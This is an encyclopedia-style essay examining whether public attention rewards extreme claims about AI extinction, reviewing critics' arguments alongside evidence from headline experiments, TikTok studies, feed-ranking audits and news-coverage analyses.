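# Does public attention reward extreme claims about AI catastrophe?

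## The claim and what would test it

Some AI researchers, company executives and writers warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Since 2023, critics have argued that the public hears these warnings so often because frightening claims bring clicks, bookings, book sales and followers. As a result, the critics say, the people who make such claims drown out colleagues with calmer views. The argument is about the attention economy, in which publishers, platforms and speakers compete for people's limited time and turn it into money, status or influence.

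In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) tried to explain why people who know AI well worry about dangers he thinks are unrealistic. He listed five incentives: large AI companies want governments to burden their competitors with rules; entrepreneurs want to excite investors; fear is an easy way to get people talking about you; fear lets a company or legislator pose as the rescuer; and new regulations create customers for firms that help others comply. Only the third is directly about public attention, and the first and last depend on receptive legislators more than on an audience. But Ng also thought attention played a further role, because he had seen people become more alarmist after early praise.

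The strongest version of the claim does not assume that anyone is lying. People look longer at a prediction of extinction than at a list of caveats. Editors notice this, and platforms rank posts by clicks. Producers invite back the people who make such predictions, and the invitations bring them money and status. After some years, the commentators the public knows are more pessimistic than informed opinion.

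### Who accuses whom

Critics made the same complaint about earlier technologies. In *The problem with pessimism porn* (Technology Liberation Front, 2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer wrote that media outlets and sensationalist authors sometimes use fear to gain influence or sell books.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, applied the complaint to AI in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had just published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt sorted the alarmists into two kinds. She used "AI Panic Marketing" for companies that advertise a product's power by saying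 they fear it, and gave Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as her example. She used "Panic-as-a-Business" for people whose product is the panic itself, and named Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. A year later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, extended the charge to newspapers and more speakers, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, and add that calling a response a technopanic does not imply that the technology is harmless.

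The accusation became prominent again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) argued that "doomers" succumb to "audience capture" and put out more content to get more attention. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called doomers fabulous at getting publicity and raising money.

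The accusers come from across the political spectrum. On the left, Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and the technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), argued that talk of extinction impresses investors while the companies do more ordinary damage. The linguist Emily Bender had told the BBC much the same in May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On the right, a commentator in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* accused the television host Anderson Cooper and his guest of wanting to stoke as much fear as possible. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto "czar", blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's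 *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

They disagree about who gains from doom talk. Marcus thinks a decade of it has made the AI companies richer, because investors take it as a sign of power, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear it will bring rules that stifle the industry. They also disagree about whether the companies are sincere. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport left that question open and condemned the companies either way. He argued that they should stop building if they believe their own warnings, and that otherwise they are profiting from the anxiety of millions. Marcus accepts, partly on Coxon's testimony, that at least some of the companies believe their warnings.

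### What counts as extreme

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People's estimates change a good deal depending on which of these outcomes they consider. Hamiel calls Coxon's prediction of extinction preposterous, but says his own estimate is certainly above zero if "disempowerment" counts.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The outcome and the date vary between speakers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several estimates: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer; as high as 20% from Elon Musk; 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and over 10% from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. Only Hubinger's has a timeframe (the next decade). Amodei's is the chance that things go "really,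 really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Reporters also describe the same estimate differently. Axios gives Hinton's range as the chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg, covering the same episode, gives it as the odds of catastrophe.

An extreme warning is a public claim that AI catastrophe is near certain, very likely or imminent, well above the middle of expert opinion in surveys. Yudkowsky qualifies because, according to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, he put humanity's chance of survival at zero. Hinton does not, because he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20% and gives no date. Altman said the worst case is "lights out for all of us" but gave no odds. The critics' lists of offenders mix all of these, so counting "doomers" on television does not measure how many extreme warnings are broadcast.

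A confident dismissal, the counterpart to an extreme warning, is a public claim that catastrophic AI risk is negligible, fictional or a marketing device, made with little or no stated doubt. For example, the science writer Michael Shermer told Yudkowsky that lightning, deer and peanut allergies are all more likely to kill him than AI is. Techdirt reprinted the message with approval. Dismissals compete with warnings for the same readers, so a test of either has to include both.

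### Four links

The claim is a chain:

1. Audiences prefer alarming claims about AI to measured ones.
2. Platforms and gatekeepers (the editors, producers, podcast hosts and publishers who decide which speakers and claims get an audience) supply the alarming claims.
3. The attention is worth something to the speaker.
4. The visible speakers therefore become more extreme.

The claim holds only if four things are true. People must be more likely to open an alarming story than a sober one, or editors gain nothing by running it. Editors and platforms must act on that preference. The attention must bring speakers money, standing or influence to count as a reward. And the rewards must affect what the public hears, either by changing speakers' views or by favoring speakers whose views differ from their colleagues'.

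The claim depends on four steps, and it can be doubtful even if each step is plausible. If each step is 80% likely to hold and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the steps are related, since editors tend to supply what audiences want, so the chance is probably higher than that. It still cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely step holds.

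Even if the chain is broken, prominent speakers may not be typical of their field, because other forces, such as donors, can make them prominent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute has said it plans to spend $100,000 a month on projects by people who make AI safety content. Such funding can bring speakers an audience even without public demand for their claims.

### Adjustment and selection

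The fourth link can come about in two ways. One is adjustment, in which a speaker changes what they say because of the attention it earns. For example, a researcher might tell a local radio station that AI has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster, and get no response. If she says "quite possibly" on a podcast the next month and the clip brings her ten thousand followers, she might be saying "almost certainly" in her talks by the end of the year.

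Selection makes speakers with certain views more visible without changing anyone's view. For example, a group of ten researchers might include one who puts the odds of disaster at 1%, eight who put them at 5% and one who puts them at 90%. If a television producer with room for one guest always invited the last of these, viewers would hear only the 90% estimate, even though the group's median is 5%.

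Critics tend to shift between alleging adjustment and alleging selection. Hamiel's audience capture is a form of adjustment. The Substack writer daveshap also alleges adjustment in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, arguing that Tegmark and Yudkowsky mistook fame for proof that they were right and now have every reason to double down. Weiss-Blatt (2026) objects to selection in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, where she argues that a documentary lent its authority to the loudest alarmists. She does so again in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, urging news organisations to seek out balanced voices instead of the gloomiest pundits. A speaker who adjusts has arguably done something wrong, but selection may occur without any speaker being at fault.

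### Evidence for each link

The cleanest evidence of audience preference would be an experiment in which people choose between versions of one story that differ only in how alarming they are. Critics often confuse whether a message attracts people with whether it moves them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) repeated his complaint about individuals who are provocative for attention or profit. In the same letter, he reported that a large British study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI had found that the extinction message largely failed, while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm did better. This finding is some evidence against an audience preference for extreme claims, but it doesn't rule one out, because people can click on a story and remain unmoved by it.

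A researcher would have to compare the share of extreme warnings among published stories or booked guests with their share among all the stories and guests on offer. The researcher would also have to count extremely optimistic claims. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that the media like exaggerated utopias as well as exaggerated catastrophes. If so, extremity sells in either direction, and it might leave the public's view of AI more polarised than gloomy.

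Measuring the value of attention would require data on speakers' fees, sales, donations and followers, and a way to separate what they gained by raising alarm from what their fame would have brought them anyway. It should also account for what speakers lose by sounding alarmed. Coxon wrote, in a post that Marcus reproduces, that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press to sound sensible. If he is right, some of the best-informed speakers have reason to sound less worried than they are.

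Testing for adjustment, in which speakers grow more extreme in response to attention, requires dated statements by the same person from before and after a burst of attention, and a way to rule out an ordinary change of mind. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away and was revising that estimate down when he left Google in 2023. A revision like that could make anyone gloomier, even without public attention. Testing for selection requires a list of the people qualified to speak, with their views and their bookings. Surveys of researchers supply some of the views.

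Critics mostly cite a few widely read articles instead. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* column on "God-like AI" that was the paper's most-read story on the day it appeared. They also cite a *Guardian* editor, Steve Rose, who said that a piece on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Rose's figure is more useful because it compares two articles, but both covered extremes, so it doesn't show how a sober article would have done.

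Such lists omit the warnings that few people noticed. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single video that it paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million. The attention that resignations receive also varies. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", and Lichtenberg puts his post at roughly 1 million views, about a hundredth of Coxon's.

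Suppose 10,000 posts predict extinction and ten of them pass a million views, while 1,000 posts take a moderate line and one of them does. Someone who counts only the hits will find ten alarming posts for every moderate one, but the success rate is one in a thousand for both. Comparing success rates requires data on the posts that didn't reach a million views, and on moderate and dismissive posts as well as alarming ones.

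Reach is how often something is displayed or played, and engagement is what people do after seeing it, such as clicking, liking, replying or sharing. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can produce several views, and a view doesn't show that anyone read the post. Lichtenberg at one point describes the views of Coxon's post as "over 100 million accounts", but the view count doesn't measure how many accounts saw it.

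### Rewards and truth

Proving all four links would not settle whether the warnings are true. An incentive to warn does weaken a warning as evidence. If a speaker would give the same warning whether or not it was true, it tells the public little, and the risk itself has to be examined. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats the doom talk as part of a sales pitch, "intentional or not", but grants that the risks can be real alongside the rewards. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because it keeps appearing. Lichtenberg infers from their work that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. Reward does not show insincerity either. People can profit from saying what they believe, and a speaker who moved from 5% to 90% in response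 to applause may believe the new number too. After listing his five incentives, Ng conceded that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess, and said he would rather argue about policies on their merits.

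## What audiences click on, share and respond to

The best experimental evidence on whether alarm attracts readers comes from Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They picked the most promising few, and the site showed these to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Every version led to the same story, so differences in clicks were normally due to the wording.

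### Negative headlines

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these randomised trials from 2013 to 2015, covering about 105,000 headline versions, 5.7 million clicks and 370 million displays. Removing the many trials that varied only the picture left 12,448 trials and 53,699 headlines. The researchers had committed to their hypotheses and methods before they received this data. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and compared the headlines within each trial. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

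The 2.3% increase is relative to a low click rate. Visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw in the analysed trials, while dividing all clicks by all displays gives about 1.5%. One more negative word adds 0.032 to 0.035 percentage points to that rate. If a site shows a headline 10,000 times and gets 140 clicks, the extra word adds about three. A reader would never notice the difference, but a publisher might, because it comes to roughly 120,000 clicks over 370 million displays.

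Other features of a headline matter far more than one negative word. In one trial, four headlines for a story about cannabis had click rates from 0.58% to 0.94%. The highest rate was 62% above the lowest, a gap many times larger than the effect of that one word.

"Negative" also covers several emotions, while the complaint about AI coverage is specifically about fear. Robertson and colleagues used a second dictionary to count words associated with particular emotions. They expected anger, fear and sadness to attract clicks, but only sadness did.

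| Emotion | Expected effect on clicks | Change in the odds of a click per standard deviation more of such words |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | +0.7% |
| Fear | More | −0.7% |
| Anger | More | No clear effect |
| Joy | Fewer | −0.9% |

Frightening words slightly reduced clicks. The result for anger was inconclusive, and a small effect in either direction remains possible. In a more exploratory analysis, Robertson and colleagues found that some mixed emotions, including outrage and disapproval, were associated with higher click rates. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people share a story than when they open one. People who share a story reveal something about themselves to others, which they don't do by clicking in private.

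The study offers limited evidence about extreme warnings, partly because counting words does not measure how extreme a claim is. "AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone" and "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" contain about the same amount of negative language, but only the second is an extreme warning. The stories also covered different subjects. The researchers sorted them into topics such as entertainment, parenting, women's rights, and government and the economy, but none of the topics was technology.

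Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks over the years, and the researchers think readers may have got used to the style. If people tire of alarming headlines in the same way, an extinction story in 2026 would attract fewer readers than the same story did in 2023.

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a later analysis of the same archive, covers 43,932 headlines and 164 million displays. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. Negative headlines raised the click rate by 14.1% when they were about a group the reader did not belong to, but by only 1.6% when they were about the reader's own group.

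A plain extinction warning has no out-group because everyone would die, whereas stories about reckless billionaires gambling with other people's lives, or hysterical "doomers" who want to stop progress, give readers someone to blame. If the finding holds for AI, hostile stories on both sides would have an advantage over sober ones, and a warning that blames nobody would gain little. However, the two studies draw on the same website and years, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

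### Fear on TikTok

*Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (Shin and Chaudhary, 2026) studied 97,234 TikTok videos about food and nutrition. Some described ordinary foods as "toxic" or "poison", or as things viewers should never eat. A Google language model processed each video and labelled it as fear or non-fear, following written instructions. When two human annotators agreed on a label, the model matched them 96% of the time, though it tended to label too many videos as fear.

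The fear videos reached fewer people, with a median of 1,033 views against 2,741 for the others, and they had fewer than half as many likes. But viewers shared the typical fear video 1.4 times per thousand views, compared with 0.6 times for the typical non-fear video. After the researchers adjusted for views, length, year and search keyword, fear videos still had 1.7 to 2.1 times as many shares per view. Discussion also lasted longer. It took 1.8 days for half of a fear video's comments to arrive, compared with one day for other videos, and 1.6 times as long after adjustment.

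Fear videos had a higher share rate than non-fear videos but fewer views, and the two kinds seem to have received about the same number of shares. Multiplying median views by median share rate gives about 1.5 shares for a fear video and 1.7 for a non-fear one. These figures are rough, since multiplying two medians doesn't give the exact median number of shares.

Disgust appeared in 26.0% of comments under fear videos and 16.9% under other videos, and anger in 21.9% and 14.0%. Fear was only slightly more common under fear videos, at 4.6% of comments against 3.4%. People also argued more under fear videos, where 13.9% of replies challenged or corrected a health claim, compared with 4.4% elsewhere. Replies that added to the alarm made up 9.1% of replies under fear videos and 1.0% elsewhere.

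The fear itself may not have caused all of this. The researchers did not collect follower counts, so the fear videos may have had fewer views because their creators were less popular. When the researchers compared fear and non-fear videos by the same creator, which removes many differences between creators, the advantage in sharing shrank to 1.22 times and the difference in how long discussion lasted was no longer statistically significant. They also could not see when TikTok had shown people each video. Comments may keep arriving because viewers come back to argue, or because the platform keeps showing the video to new viewers.

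Fear did not make Upworthy's visitors more likely to open a story or give the TikTok videos a larger audience, but it was associated with more sharing and argument. These results are consistent with each other if fear mainly affects how people respond to content they have already seen.

### Messages about AI

Most of the evidence on AI itself is about what people say moves them. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested extinction messages against other warnings. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed 1,063 people in the United States four messages at a time and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Each person did this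 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times on average. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so respondents were not simply put off by mass death. The reason may be that people already know what a weapon is, while the researchers describe extinction by AI as abstract and unprecedented.

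The method ranks the messages, so one must come last even if all of them are powerful. All 18 messages were warnings, so the test did not compare warnings with calm messages about AI. It also did not compare moderate and extreme versions of the same warning. The test shows that Americans found extinction a less compelling reason to act than unemployment, but not whether they would find a 90% chance of extinction more compelling than a 5% chance.

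The foundation also had a stake in the result. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with jobs and children, win regulation on those grounds, and extend it to catastrophic risks later. Seismic had already identified these two themes in a June 2025 survey, and the researchers present the message test as confirmation. They wrote the messages themselves, and weak extinction messages would have helped their case. But they take the risk of extinction seriously and had no reason to want the public to be indifferent to it. The British study that Ng reported had a similar result, which makes it less likely that Seismic's wording alone explains the result.

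Answering a survey question is different from clicking on a story. The survey showed every respondent every message, so the messages didn't have to compete for attention. Respondents also had to make a considered judgement about political action, and they may have preferred answers that sounded responsible. A click takes a second, is private, and commits the reader to nothing. Many people will open a story about a plane crash without wanting to write to anyone about aviation rules, and an extinction headline could similarly attract many readers but few signatures.

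Google searches are closer to clicks, because people make them in private and for their own reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and September 2025. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement on the risk, signed by many prominent people. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. This is some evidence that a concrete story about one person interests the public more than the end of humanity does. But few people who read an article about extinction will search for that exact phrase, and the researchers call search data a limited guide.

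Extinction arguments can persuade people who have time to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk on the subject, which included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well moved less. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend and began with an unusually high estimate, so the result is weak evidence about the general public and no evidence about what makes someone click. Still, given this result, Seismic's test can't be taken to show that people always dismiss the subject.

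YouTube offers data on what people actually watch, but so far it is mostly inconclusive. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) sorted 157 videos about AI by the themes in their titles and descriptions, including privacy, lost jobs, misinformation and optimism. It describes a public that is fascinated by what AI can do and anxious about its effects. The sample is small, and because creators choose their own titles, a gloomy video may draw a large audience only because its creator is popular. To separate the effect of the title from that of the creator's popularity, YouTube or a creator would have to show the same video to random viewers under different titles, as Upworthy did with its stories.

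### Ranking by predicted engagement

People don't choose most of what appears in a social media feed. The platform chooses it, by guessing what each user will react to. In January 2026, X released the code for its main "For You" feed, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. According to the description that X published with the code, the feed works roughly as follows:

1. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform.
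2. A model based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates the probability that this user will engage with each post in various ways.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the post a score.
4. It filters the posts and ranks the remaining ones by score.

X scores each candidate post with a weighted sum, *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the probability of one kind of reaction and each *w* is the weight X gives that reaction. X later added more sources of candidate posts, including advertisements, but kept the same scoring.

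The weights can matter as much as the probabilities. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, examines an earlier release, from 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. According to a document in that release, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75.

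Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking a measured post about AI, a 0.5% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. A like counts as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so the post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 1 + 0.002 × 27, or about 0.08. Now suppose the chances for an alarming post are 2%, 1% and 1%. It scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.29. The alarming post is half as likely to be liked but scores nearly four times as high, almost entirely because users are more likely to reply to it.

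This sum doesn't measure whether a post is frightening or true. The alarming post scores higher only on the assumption that it provokes more replies. Under these weights, a reply calling the post's writer a crank would count as much as one that agreed, so people who argue with extinction claims could help to spread them. Angry replies from worried people could likewise help to spread a scornful dismissal.

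The 2023 release left out important parameters and all the data, so outsiders cannot calculate what a real feed would contain. They have to compare feeds instead, usually against a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

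The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Anxiety, the study's closest measure to fear, was higher by about half as much, at 0.23 standard deviations, and sadness was higher by 0.22. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side.

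Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But when Milli and colleagues asked users which tweets they wanted to see, the ranked feed did only slightly better overall, and its political tweets did worse than those in the chronological feed. This is direct evidence that what people pay attention to can differ from what they say they want, at least in politics. It is also a reason not to treat Seismic's survey as a forecast of what would do well in a feed.

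Later studies found related effects after Musk took over the platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed and political activists 27% more often. Some users who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and those who switched away from it kept following the accounts they had found there, so extra reach can bring an account lasting followers.

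The most recent audit, Morosini, Cen and colleagues' *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, just after the American presidential election. A language model controlled each account and reacted to posts as a made-up person with political views drawn from survey data. Across more than 200,000 displays of posts, the ranked feed had a larger share of toxic, polarising and political posts than the chronological feed. The agents may not behave like real users, especially since their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five. X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having more posts to choose from.

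### How much of this applies to AI extinction claims

None of the three audits reports results for posts about AI, and neither Upworthy study tested extinction headlines. The evidence on AI itself supports only the narrow conclusion that, when people compare warnings, they find extinction one of the weaker reasons to take political action. This counts against the idea that the public is eager for the most extreme claim, but it doesn't show whether an extinction headline gets more readers than a sober one.

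The findings on clicks give critics little support, even if they apply fully to stories about AI. Readers generally prefer negative headlines, but only slightly, and headlines with words of fear got slightly fewer clicks. Judging by Upworthy's results alone, a sad story about AI, or one with a villain, would attract more clicks than a terrifying one.

Critics have a better case on sharing and argument. Extinction claims provoke angry disagreement, and a feed that gives heavy weight to replies will favour posts that provoke it. Evidence from food videos or political tweets supports each part of that mechanism, but the parts may not work together in the same way for AI. Someone who watches a video about poisonous cereal can check their cupboard and warn their family, whereas a forecast about superintelligent machines gives viewers much less to do or pass on. Trippenbach and colleagues argue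 that people engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

Coxon's resignation post shows that a frightening claim about AI can spread very widely, but such successes may be atypical. Some of the food-fear videos had hundreds of thousands of views, but the typical one did worse than an ordinary video about food.

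None of this research compares how audiences respond to claims that catastrophe is nearly certain and claims that it is possible, which is the comparison the critics' claim depends on. A news site could test this by randomly showing readers different headlines for the same article, which put the chance of disaster at 5%, 50% or 99%, or dismissed the danger altogether. With a click rate of 1.4%, the test would need millions of displays to detect a difference as small as the one negative words made in Upworthy's headlines.

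## How news organisations cover AI extinction claims

News organisations write far more about AI's effects on jobs, elections and privacy than about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles on AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 2.8% of them raised an existential risk. This low share is evidence against the idea that editors run the most frightening claim they can find. But critics mostly point to magazine covers and much-read stories, and the share doesn't measure how frightening the most prominent articles were.

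### How often extinction comes up

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 41 keywords related to AI. They limited the results to national news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning, and tried to download every article. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links prevented about three-quarters of the downloads, leaving 42,853 articles. They then used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to identify the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, summarise each harmful effect and sort the harms into categories.

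The model found harmful effects in 16,312 articles. The researchers report percentages of this smaller group, which are much higher than the corresponding shares of all AI coverage. The last column below gives those shares.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles reporting harm | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
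| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

An article can fall into several of these categories. The regional figures are also shares of articles that report harm, not of all AI news. Existential risks appeared in 6.7% of those articles in North America and 9.0% in Europe. Societal risks appeared in 50.9% of the North American articles.

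Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand, and GPT-4o put about 15% of these into a plainly wrong category. The researchers reported results only for categories in which the model found at least 70% of the examples that the humans found. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly included none, the true share would be about 10% of the articles reporting harm, or 4% of all articles, so extinction would still be a minor theme.

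A more serious limitation is that the method counts mentions, so an article that brings up extinction in its last paragraph counts as much as one that puts it in the headline. The category is also broad and includes wars that begin because people lose control of AI, and systems that act against human interests. It does not separate claims that catastrophe is nearly certain from claims that it is possible, so nobody can work out from these figures how many extreme warnings the outlets carried. The average covers almost three years, and extinction may have taken up much more of the news in the spring of 2023, when the open letter and the extinction statement came out.

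Among articles reporting harm, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of those from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets. The share was 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Oceania, but the sample included very few of their articles.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up study covering six countries, compares how American outlets with different politics describe the same kinds of risk. It uses a classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that has no separate category for existential risk and puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that reported harm, but that figure is a poor measure of extinction coverage. Within the category, left-wing outlets wrote mostly about unreliable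 products, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards users can easily break, while right-wing outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

Even in right-wing outlets, extinction was not the main worry. Malicious use was the subject of 43.1% of their articles, and discrimination and toxic content of 36.1%. Many of these complained that governments or companies were making AI "woke". Right-wing outlets also supplied only 5.8% of the American sample (about 460 articles). If editors choose AI stories to please their readers, these results suggest that stories about a familiar political enemy please them more than stories about extinction.

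### Industry news and its tone

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers who studied AI coverage mostly complained that it was too kind to the industry. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, covered eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles followed an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote while he was the institute's director. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

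Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most researchers reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Researchers in Canada also found few critical voices. Much of this work predates the extinction warnings of 2023, so it cannot show how editors treated them. Nielsen thought that early research on British headlines about ChatGPT came closer to what Weiss-Blatt had described, because those headlines swung between great promise and imminent danger.

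Newer studies still find more positive coverage than negative. *Generative Artificial Intelligence. A data-driven analysis* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to classify the tone of 293,729 mainstream articles from January 2022 to July 2025. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative. Much of the positive coverage was about investment, start-ups and business awards. The paper's list of the main stories of May and June 2023 includes Nvidia's share price, new features in Google's search engine and the Greek government's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools, but not the extinction statement of late May. This may be partly because most of the search terms were phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model", which the statement did not use.

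The same researchers looked at 4,813 articles from "unverified sources", meaning outlets that fact-checkers or the European Union's diplomatic service had linked to false information. Some of these articles discussed an AI apocalypse and human extinction, and some promised almost magical benefits. One example came from *The Nation*, a long-established American magazine, so the group is not limited to obscure websites. Neutral articles were still the most common.

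A positive average partly reflects what researchers count as AI news. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies as positive. Coverage of companies that adopt a new tool will tend to be favourable because the companies supply much of the information. We can learn little from it about how the same newspapers handle a scientist's warning.

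*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 news articles about AI with 4,000 that mentioned AI, or seemed to, but were mainly about something else. Both sets came from the same 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and the AI articles covered January 2022 to September 2024. The study used two language models to assess the tone of each article and summarise its moral in a sentence.

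Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But North American outlets were more negative about other subjects than about AI, with 40.8% of their comparison articles negative. Their AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from other regions, though this gap shrank to 5.0 points when the researchers adjusted for their more negative tone.

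Most of the caution therefore seems to come from a general habit of North American journalism. Commercial pressure may help explain that habit, but it doesn't specifically reward alarm about AI. North American coverage also stood out for fairly ordinary morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. Someone who reads a lot of this news might well become suspicious of AI companies without expecting them to end the world.

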